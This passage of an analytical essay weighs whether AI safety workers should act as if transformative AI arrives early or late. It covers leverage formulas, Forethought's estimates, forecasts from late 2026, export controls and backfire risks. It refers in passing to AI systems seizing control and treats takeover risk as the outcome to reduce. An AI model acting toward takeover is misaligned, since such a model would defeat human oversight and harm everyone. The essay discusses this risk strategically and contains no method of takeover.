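Imprecise credences need not prevent a person from choosing, though. Under the liberal rule, someone with two job offers may take either one, although their evidence doesn't require either choice. The rule likewise permits someone to act on a wager without requiring anyone else to do so.

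Defenders of cluelessness can also point out that ordinary choices are easier to assess. People usually choose a job for its effects on a few lives over a few decades, they know others who have done similar work, and they can leave if it goes badly. Someone who gives up caffeine can find out within weeks whether they sleep better, but a donor who buys bednets will never learn how the nets affected the population a thousand years later.

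## The case for acting as if AI timelines are short, and the opposite case

Unlike the donor who buys bednets, people who work on AI safety will probably find out during their careers whether transformative AI came early or late. Until then, they have to divide their effort between two rival hypotheses, each with substantial probability. Even a perfect tie between them would not justify doing nothing.

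Cotton-Barratt's formula compares the two cases by multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by the ratio of their leverage. Forecasters argue constantly about the probability ratio. The leverage ratio gets much less attention, although it can reverse the answer.

### Why an early arrival might give more leverage

Ryan Greenblatt thinks that most people in AI safety should focus on short timelines, and gives four reasons to expect more leverage there.

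One consideration is neglect, which is the reason behind the short-timelines wager. With twenty years to prepare, governments and large institutions would probably join the effort, and one more researcher would make less difference.

It is also easier to choose useful work if timelines are short. Someone preparing for 2028 knows roughly which companies will build the most capable systems and how they will train them, while someone preparing for 2045 has to guess and may solve a problem that later methods do not have.

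Greenblatt also considers short timelines riskier, and thinks that most kinds of safety work achieve more when the risk is higher. The last reason is that people think more concretely about events that are close, which may protect them from some biases.

The argument from risk holds only up to a point, because extra work matters most when the outcome is in the balance. A simple model puts the chance p of avoiding takeover on an S-shaped logistic curve:

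p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where x measures how far safety work has got relative to the difficulty of the problem. A little more work then raises p in proportion to the slope of the curve, p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50%. The table compares two people with invented estimates.

| | Takeover risk if AI comes early | Takeover risk if AI comes late | Slope if early | Slope if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
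| Moderately worried person | 50% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Severe pessimist | 95% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Both think AI is more dangerous if it comes early. But the first has almost three times as much leverage if it comes early, while the pessimist has about five times as much if it comes late, because the pessimist thinks an early arrival is nearly hopeless.

Another argument for acting as if timelines are short is that work for an early arrival has to happen now, whereas work for a late arrival can often wait until we know there is time for it. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful on longer ones and does little harm there, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones.

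Some slow projects cannot wait, though. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for state office, who may need a decade to reach a more influential position. Building a community of AI safety researchers in China would also take years. These projects would lose much of their value if they were put off until 2033.

Whether short timelines are neglected is partly a question of fact, and people who know the field disagree about it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi complains that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help if AGI arrives within ten years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that most nontechnical people in AI safety are following plans that are unlikely to help within 6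 to 12 months.

Jurkovic and Tsvi could both be right, since a three-year plan is too slow for Jurkovic and too hurried for Tsvi. Nobody seems to have counted how many people are already preparing for each scenario, which newcomers need to know to judge how much difference they could make.

### What grows in the meantime

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill made the opposite case in a January 2026 piece for Forethought. They compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

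If AI timelines are long, people have more time to build up money, skills and knowledge. Taylor and MacAskill put the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, at 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2 to 6. Researchers would also understand the problem better. Some dangers that now worry them, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup, have received detailed public analysis only in the last few years.

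The same growth supports the argument from neglect, because each extra contributor adds less to a larger field. If every doubling of the field's resources reduces risk by the same amount, and the field is four times as large by 2035, an hour of work that year will achieve a quarter of what it achieves now. But a dollar invested today that also grows fourfold by then will achieve as much as it would if spent now.

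If a saver's money grows as fast as the field, that growth therefore offsets the advantage of spending while the field is more neglected. Nobody can save hours of work this way, although a student may become much more skilled or influential over eight years. This is one reason funders and experienced researchers might reasonably focus on different dates.

However, savings might not grow in the scenario where people need them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major funders of AI safety have much of their wealth invested in AI. A crash would probably mean slower AI progress, so these funders might have the least money if timelines are long.

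*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a forum discussion from August 2026, includes a more basic objection to waiting. The objection is that by the time savers want to spend, either a catastrophe will have made their money useless or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. This assumes that only survival is at stake. A commenter pointed out that MacAskill also sees large differences between the futures in which humanity survives, and money might still affect which of those futures we get.

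AI systems may later do much of the work themselves. Taylor and MacAskill expect slower progress after automation if automation comes late, which would leave more time to employ human-level AI researchers under human control. Money could then pay for far more research than it can now, but the research people do today might prove unnecessary.

*Which questions can't we punt?* has a simple example of this second effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that later AI systems will do more than 100 times as much work on some question, and a 50% chance that they will add nothing appreciable. If today's work would be worth 1 unit without their help, its expected value is about

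(½ × 1) + (½ × 0.01) ≈ 0.5.

If there is at most a 50% chance that later effort will increase a hundredfold, that possibility reduces the expected value of starting now by no more than half. Uncertainty shrinks differences in leverage that look enormous when we consider one scenario at a time.

### Saving the future and improving it

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two kinds of impact. *Takeover impact* is the value of making takeover less likely, which Forethought calculates as described earlier. *Trajectory impact* is the increase in the value of a future without takeover, multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover.

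Work to prevent AI-assisted coups by humans, for example, has trajectory impact. Suppose it would make a future without takeover 10 units better, and that the risk of takeover is 40% if AI comes early and 20% if it comes late. The work is then worth 6 units in the first case and 8 in the second. Here a higher risk of takeover lowers leverage, which is the opposite of Greenblatt's argument. Greenblatt finds this the most appealing objection to focusing on short timelines, but currently doubts that such work should take up a large share of people's effort or that it has more leverage on long timelines.

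For takeover impact, the value of what people save also matters. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated it as the probability of reaching a "near-best" future, given that AI does not take over. They broke this into four probabilities, each conditional on success in the rows above it. (They set a fifth factor to 1 because they had no strong view on how it varied.)

| Probability of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
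|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

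On Taylor's figures, a future after a 2035 arrival is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much as one after a 2027 arrival. On MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. Someone who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to lower it by more than 1.29 or 1.54 points in the 2027 scenario to have more leverage there. Both authors give 2045 a lower value than 2035, mostly because they expect authoritarian governments, and China's in particular, to have more influence by then. (Taylor's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, but this does not change the order.)

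The first row shows how delicate these comparisons are. Taylor considers which country might gain a decisive advantage over all others. In the 2027 scenario, there is an 85% chance that it is the United States, with a 22% risk of a coup there, and a 10% chance that it is China, where Taylor puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50%. The total risk is

(0.85 × 0.22) + (0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 24%.

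The same sum for 2035 is (0.55 × 0.10) + (0.30 × 0.50), or about 20%. The American part of the risk falls by 13 percentage points and the Chinese part rises by 10, so the total falls by only about 3. If China's chance in 2035 were 40% instead of 30%, with everything else the same, concentration of power would be more likely in 2035 than in 2027.

The last two rows of the table affect the ratios most and are the least well supported. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the final row. If each author had given that row the same probability for 2027 as for 2035, the ratios would fall to about 1.19 and 1.30.

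The Forethought verdicts depend on who is acting:

| Who is acting, and for what | Scenario with the most leverage |
|---|---|
| Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work against takeover now | Nearer 2027 |
| Funders of work against takeover | Nearer 2035 |
| People trying to improve the future without takeover | Tentatively, nearer 2045 |

Experienced people can plausibly achieve at least 30% to 50% more risk reduction if AI comes early, enough to make up for the lower value of the future in that case. Money is harder to use quickly because new projects take time to hire and train staff. For trajectory impact, humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if AI comes late, but the safety community will probably have less influence over AI projects by then. The community now has close ties to the leading companies, which it could lose if a government took over the leading projects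 or if they moved to China.

Taylor and MacAskill trust their method more than their numbers. They first expected the future to be worth most on long timelines, but changed their minds after giving more weight to China's prospects. They say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. A ratio of 1.29 or 1.54 is well within that margin of error.

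### Turning the multipliers round

Trevor Levin, who writes about careers in AI policy, published a calculation in 2026 that favours short timelines much more strongly. Levin argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, since these may come before or after any given technical milestone. He took rough weights that Greenblatt had endorsed for four periods and multiplied each by an estimate of leverage.

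The bottom three rows of the table, which are not Levin's, use the same weights but invert the multipliers, so leverage is lowest in the early years and highest in the late ones.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Levin's multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Product | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Share of the total | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
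| Inverted multiplier | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 5 | 25 | 20 | 120 |
| Share of the total | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% |

The years before 2029 get the largest share with Levin's multipliers. If the multipliers are inverted, those years get almost nothing and the years after 2036 get more than two thirds, even though nobody's beliefs about when the important decisions will happen have changed.

Levin applies the method to someone considering a master's degree in public policy. The degree would take up 2027 and 2028 and make the student 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the student could work for seven years without the degree, or for five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, the two options would tie.

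With the weights in the table, by taking the degree the student gives up the early period, which has a weight of 15, and gains 40% of the next two, which is 0.4 × 45 = 18. The degree is slightly better. If we multiply the early period's weight by 3, the loss grows to 45 and the student should start work at once. If we multiply it by 1/3, the loss shrinks to 5 and the degree is much better. The two options tie when leverage in the early years is 1.2 times leverage in the middle years, so the choice depends on whether the true ratio is above or below 1.2.

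Levin's evidence cannot settle this. Levin got the multipliers by crudely adapting the median answers to a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. Levin says the multipliers may be totally wrong, and finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones.

Forethought's estimates offer a rough check for work against takeover, although their dates are for the automation of research rather than for important decisions. If the future is worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much after a later arrival, early leverage is three times as great only for someone who can reduce risk by about 3.9 or 4.6 times as much in the early case. That might be true of a researcher inside a leading AI company. The inverted multiplier of 1/3 fits someone who can reduce risk by only about half as much in the early case, which could describe a first-year student or a foundation that has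 not yet hired staff. Using one set of multipliers for the whole field hides these differences.

A person who finds Levin's multipliers and the inverted ones equally credible might want to average them. But the result depends on which period's leverage we fix at 1. If we fix leverage in the middle years at 1, early leverage is 3 or 1/3 with equal probability, which averages 5/3. The student would then lose 15 × 5/3 = 25 by taking the degree and gain 18, so should not take it. If we fix early leverage at 1 instead, leverage in the middle years averages 5/3. The student would then lose 15 and gain 18 × 5/3 = 30, so should take it.

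The two versions contain the same ratios but disagree because an average of ratios depends on which quantity we hold fixed. We can resolve this by estimating absolute amounts, such as how many percentage points of risk a year of work would remove in each period. That would require evidence about what safety work has achieved so far and how quickly its returns fall as more people join.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

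Evidence about probabilities changed quickly in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

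Several forecasters then shortened their timelines, but for different milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two. The first, a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the same milestones. Jurkovic forecasts superintelligence, which Mowshowitz notes usually means AI that can do almost everything better than people can.

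| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, earlier in 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Jurkovic, 13 November | Superintelligence | Median perhaps in early 2028 |
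| Mowshowitz, 18 November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% during 2027 |

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down.

Häggström (2026) reports in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, thinks AI systems could plausibly seize control within 6 to 12 months unless people act quickly, though Christiano stresses how uncertain this is.

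These forecasters have changed their estimates a lot in a short time. In December 2024, Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* gave a median of 2027 for AGI. By February 2026, Jurkovic had moved it to the end of 2029 because AI was having less effect on the world than expected. An edit to the same post in November moved it back to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report.

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. In August 2026, the group judged that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Three months later, it concluded that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the group's most aggressive August forecast, this much acceleration by November had less than a 4% chance.

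A surprise that large should shift people's credences, but Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason they changed their view was one report about one company. Their simpler methods also give different dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher, from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Most of those methods extend a recent trend, so their dates would be misleading if the trend were a brief spurt.

Recent experience does count against dismissing early dates as hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short record, and the last forecasts in the table are for a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

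### What the new forecasts change

Greenblatt had already moved towards shorter timelines before METR's report. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt raised the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly below 30%, and called these guesses unstable. Jurkovic quotes a later comment by Greenblatt that the *AI 2027* scenario does not reach the present speed-up until around March 2027. But Greenblatt does not seem to have published new weights for the four periods in Levin's calculation.

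Taylor and MacAskill do not seem to have revised their estimates either. New forecasts would change the probability of each arrival date, but would not directly change their ratios of 1.29 and 1.54, which compare the value of the future *given* each date. Researchers also have less time to prepare for automation by the end of 2027. They had almost two years when the Forethought note appeared, but only about 13 months by December 2026, so an 18-month project started then would finish too late to have leverage in that scenario.

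Suppose we change the probabilities for Levin's student, so that the years before 2029 get a weight of 50% instead of 15% and the weights of the other three periods shrink in proportion. The two middle periods then add up to about 26%, so the degree is worth 0.4 × 26, or about 11. Even with the inverted multiplier of 1/3, the student would lose about 17 by missing the early years. Starting work at once is now better on either view of leverage.

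| Multiplier for the early years | Weight on the early years above which the student should skip the degree |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 1/3 | 39% |

At weights below 7%, the degree is better with any of these multipliers, and above 39% it is worse with all of them. Between those values, which include Greenblatt's 15%, the choice depends on which estimate of leverage the student believes. The new forecasts don't necessarily push the weight above 39%, because important decisions may come some time after AI can automate research. Greenblatt's weights for decisions fall noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecasts of capabilities.

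The weight should also reflect the chance of a deliberate slowdown, which the November forecasts leave out. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a much slower pace, and Jurkovic wants nontechnical people to spend the next 6 to 12 months trying to bring one about. If such efforts succeed, the important decisions will come later and the degree will look better again. Mowshowitz would reject both a plan that needs more time than 2027 allows and one that has no fallback if the crucial events come later.

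## How acting on short timelines can backfire if timelines prove long

If Levin's student skips the degree and AI then arrives late, the student has missed a benefit but harmed nobody. If AI came late, some other acts that make sense on short timelines would leave the world worse off than doing nothing. For these acts, long timelines are closer to a mirror hypothesis than to a rival one.

### Gains that people miss

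Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, lists many projects whose benefits come only after several years, such as completing a PhD, writing a book, founding a research field or working up through a large organisation. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and seventeen years later more than 10,000 people had joined. Ord didn't understand the phrase "AI governance" when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Someone who had been sure in 2009 or 2016 that AI would transform the world within three years would have had little reason to start either project.

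Ord estimates how much value such projects lose because they might finish too late. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, including time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for readers. Ord thinks there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. After writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, Ord believed there was no time to write another, but now thinks that argument was weaker than it seemed. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would halve their estimate of the book's value, which is still a smaller reduction than many people would guess.

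Ord accepts that the neglect of AI safety today can matter more than the chance of being late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

The cancellation condition already accounts for missed gains of this kind, because the cost c includes the value of the best alternative. They can make an act a poor choice, but not worse than doing nothing.

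### How much harm is acceptable

Let p be the probability of short timelines, B the benefit of an act if they are short, and H the harm it does if they are long. Leaving aside the cost of acting, the cancellation condition becomes

pB > (1 − p)H,

which is the same as

H / B < p / (1 − p).

| Probability of short timelines | Harm may be up to |
|---|---|
| 10% | one ninth of the benefit |
| 25% | one third of the benefit |
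| 50% | the whole benefit |
| 75% | three times the benefit |

If short timelines have a 25% probability, long timelines are three times as probable, so an act is worth doing only if its harm on long timelines is less than a third of its benefit on short ones. Suppose an act would do 12 units of good on short timelines, which gives an expected benefit of 3 units. If it would do 2 units of harm on long timelines, the expected harm is 1.5 units, so the act is worth doing. If it would do 6 units of harm, the expected harm is 4.5 units, so it isn't worth doing.

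H is an average, so an act with a one in ten chance of doing 30 units of harm if AI comes late counts as doing 3 units.

The meaning of "short" also depends on the act. Evaluating a campaign that can succeed only during 2027 requires the probability that AI arrives in time for that campaign to matter, while for a policy that would help for ten years, the probability for the whole decade is enough. People who use a single value of p for every act will be too cautious about some and too bold about others.

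### When a named year passes

Naming a year to draw attention to an early danger can make later warnings less credible. Listeners remember the year and forget the uncertainty around it. When the year passes without the danger arriving, they conclude that the whole concern was mistaken and ignore the next warning, which may come when the danger is close.

Ord observes that academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will then look wrong half the time. Naming the most likely year instead of the median can be worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but with only a 27% chance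 of arrival by then. By that distribution, a forecast of 2028 had a 73% chance of being too early.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a similar worry about dramatic demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. In *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025), an essay on what to do if short timelines are right, he fears that if the misuse doesn't follow, advocates will look like Chicken Little and policymakers will then pay less attention to later risks.

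*AI 2027* is the obvious test, because its title contains a year. Ord expects that in 2027 some people will dismiss its authors and the wider community, because many media outlets reported an illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction. The scenario's authors have graded it twice. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted that AI systems would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

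By August 2026, the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also reported that some of the scenario's predictions were clearly wrong. The scenario predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and its largest error was about how prominent AI would be in surveys of the public. They calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers by mid-2027.

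This is a good record for such a detailed story, but forecasters with good records can still be misread. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post correcting common misunderstandings of how its forecasts had changed. The group had moved its dates later during 2025, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. We should expect such changes from people who follow the evidence, but a hostile reader can present them as proof that nobody knows anything. So far the damage looks small, since senators seldom invite witnesses they consider discredited, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

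### Forecasts that were too slow

Over the past two years, the evidence has gone against people who expected slow progress more than against people who expected fast progress. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it reached 94% by September. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic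 was earning around $65 billion.

Forecasts over shorter periods and for specific tests have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but too high on SWE-bench Verified, where they expected 88% and the actual score was 81%.

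Forecast dates for more advanced AI have also moved closer. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", estimates that expert medians moved from roughly 2060 to 2033 in six years. Aschenbrenner's forecast is still among the earliest, but the others are now closer to it.

All this makes it less likely that people will soon dismiss early warnings as hype, but it has less bearing on how much would be lost if timelines do prove long. In 2035, critics would remember that a promised transformation had not happened, and they would hardly care that revenue forecasts for 2026 had been too low. Some dated predictions will also be tested soon. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt made that prediction precise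 enough to check and gave it about a 6% chance. The recent acceleration may have made that figure too low, but the date is only weeks away.

Forecasters can easily avoid most of this risk by giving a range instead of a single date. Ord imagines a policymaker who hears Kokotajlo's full distribution and sums it up by saying that AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that even this range is wrong. That summary still gives a government good reason to prepare, and it wouldn't be refuted if AI failed to arrive in any particular year. Forecasters would lose only some attention, since a title with a date probably attracts more readers than a title with a range.

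### Chip export controls

In 2022, the United States began restricting exports to China of the advanced Nvidia chips used to train and run AI. If transformative AI arrives while China is short of chips, the controls will have limited Chinese developers at the most important time. But the controls also give Chinese companies more reason to make their own chips. If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035, they will have had 13 years to do so, and Ord thinks the controls might well have helped China get ahead by then. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when drafting the controls but was thinking about shorter timelines.

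Recent evidence supports the short-term benefit. New US rules took effect on 19 November 2026 and bar data centres outside the United States from supplying Chinese clients with large amounts of computing power without a licence. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, report that such centres provide roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the loss "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans. Chinese factories can't fill the gap quickly. The chipmaker SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), Chinese AI companies had been steadily catching up with their American rivals, and the restrictions could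 slow them down.

Smuggling and other leaks reduce this benefit. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. The two governments count differently, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records their first destination. But many of the servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia had such high average prices that they must have included AI chips.

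There is also evidence for the long-term harm. The analysts Kok and colleagues interviewed expect the new rules to turn home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority. In *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, Khalid (2026) cites a February 2026 analysis which found that China's makers of chip-manufacturing equipment had matured more than would have seemed plausible a few years earlier. In *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, Klement (2026) reports a European Commission study in which China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023, despite successive bans.

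Klement's figure is weak evidence of backfire, because most of that period came before the 2022 controls and the figure covers every kind of chip. More generally, growth in China's industry counts as harm only if the controls caused it. Beijing has pursued self-reliance for years. It recently withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips to enter the mainland from Hong Kong, and it has urged firms to buy Chinese chips. A government that turns down American chips would presumably have supported its own chipmakers without any controls. EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026) quotes a security expert saying that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back its industry.

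Still, Nvidia supplied 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. If it withdraws, Chinese chipmakers will gain customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia's better chips, and sales on that scale pay for research. The export controls have probably sped up China's industry somewhat, but none of this evidence shows by how much.

Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. A delay helps a great deal if the decisive events happen during it but very little if they happen afterwards, so people with different timelines can accept this conclusion and still disagree about the policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* accordingly puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, at the center of the debate over the controls.

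In the threshold, p is the probability that transformative AI arrives before China catches up in chips. If China would catch up in 2035, Ord's distribution puts p somewhere between 20% and 50%, so the most harm the controls could do and still pass is between a quarter of the benefit and the whole of it. Greenblatt gives even odds of automated AI research by early 2031, so if that is the event that matters, the controls could pass even if the harm were somewhat larger than the benefit. If China would catch up later, p would be higher and there would be less time for the harm.

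### Spending money, goodwill and staff too early

If timelines prove long, a funder who spent money on a crash programme has usually only missed the gain from saving it or paying for slower work. The programme does harm when it also damages something that later work will need.

Clark's first example is AI companies tightening their security so much that spies and disloyal employees would find it very hard to steal anything. This would help if AI were about to become dangerous, but it would be "extremely unpleasant and annoying" for staff. Companies might therefore abandon the rules after a few years, and could then be less willing to adopt them again when the danger was real. Clark's second example is a law requiring outside experts to test AI models before release. Such a law would slow developers down and could provoke a backlash like the one in 2024 against SB 1047, a California AI safety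 bill.

People can use themselves up in the same way. Suppose a researcher who would normally do one unit of work a year for ten years works 50% harder for two years and then leaves the field, exhausted. If transformative AI arrives after two years, the researcher has gained one unit. If it arrives after ten, the researcher has done 3 units instead of 10 and has lost 7. The sprint is worthwhile only if the probability of the early arrival is above 7/8, or 87.5%. But if only one researcher in ten burns out, and the rest return to their usual pace, the sprint gains a little even if AI comes late:

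(0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 7) = 0.2 units.

The risk of exhaustion therefore matters far more here than the exact timelines, and it is also much easier to reduce.

### Favours for the people in power

An advocate who expects AI within two years must work with today's governments and company leaders, so it can seem reasonable to stay silent about some abuse, or to present AI safety as part of one party's programme, in return for influence. Ord argues that anyone who takes long timelines seriously should be less willing to compromise their values like this, since different people may be in control when AI arrives. For example, if AI arrives in 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after the next one.

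Ord breaks Kokotajlo's distribution for AI's arrival down by presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. Suppose a compromise helps only if AI arrives in the current term, and does harm if AI arrives later, by making everyone else suspicious of the advocate's cause. The compromise is then worth making only if the harm is at most 28/72, or about 39%, of the benefit. The more recent forecasts from Kokotajlo's group would raise that limit. If the probability for the current term were 50%, the harm could be as large as the benefit.

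Doing the Trump administration a favour may bring little influence even if timelines are short. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that some people think this administration is unusually unlikely to follow advice on AI safety regulation. A successor who sees AI safety as their opponents' cause could also undo more than the favour achieved. Technical briefings open equally to every party carry much less of this risk.

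### High-variance plays

A high-variance strategy raises the chance of both very good and very bad results. Such strategies are tempting when failure already looks likely, as it does to many people who expect AI soon.

Suppose a safety effort succeeds if it reaches 10 points. It would reach only 7 on short timelines and 12 on long ones. A bold campaign is equally likely to add or subtract 5 points.

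| | Without the campaign | With the campaign | Change in the chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 7: certain failure | 12 or 2 | +50 points |
| Long timelines | 12: certain success | 17 or 7 | −50 points |

The campaign adds nothing to the average score, but it helps on short timelines, where there is nothing to lose, and does harm on long timelines, where there is a great deal to lose. Because the harm equals the benefit, the campaign raises the overall chance of success only if p, the probability of short timelines, is above 50%. With p at 25%, it lowers that chance by 25 percentage points.

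In a 2022 post, Simeon Campos proposed different AI governance strategies for different timelines. One commenter was "extremely worried" by high-variance strategies and argued that they look good mostly to people who treat a timeline as a single date or a very sharp peak. Someone who is 90% confident of an early arrival would run the campaign in the table, but not someone whose broad distribution gives an early arrival only a 40% chance.

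The commenter also mentioned the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of many people can make a risky play alone, whether it happens depends on whoever is most optimistic about it. If ten people consider a harmful play, and each has an independent one in ten chance of misjudging it as good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who finds that many well-informed colleagues have decided against a play should take this as evidence that it would backfire.

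Campos disagreed that the downsides of fast-moving strategies outweigh the benefits, and gave the less dramatic example of a funder who supports a good but not ideal project instead of waiting two years for better founders. Campos thought people in AI governance were too averse to such risks. Both views could be right, since a mediocre project usually just fails, while a reckless public campaign can damage other people's work.

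### How well the work carries over

Greenblatt wants people doing short-timeline work to think about its downsides on long timelines, but says these are "usually not that big of a deal". If Greenblatt is right that such work usually transfers well to long timelines, it should rarely backfire.

Transfer changes the threshold. If the act also brings a benefit T on long timelines, it is better than doing nothing when

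pB + (1 − p)T > (1 − p)H.

If p is 25% and B is 12 units, acting on short timelines breaks even when the harm is 4 units and none of the benefit carries over. If a quarter of the benefit carries over, T is 3 units and the break-even harm rises to 7.

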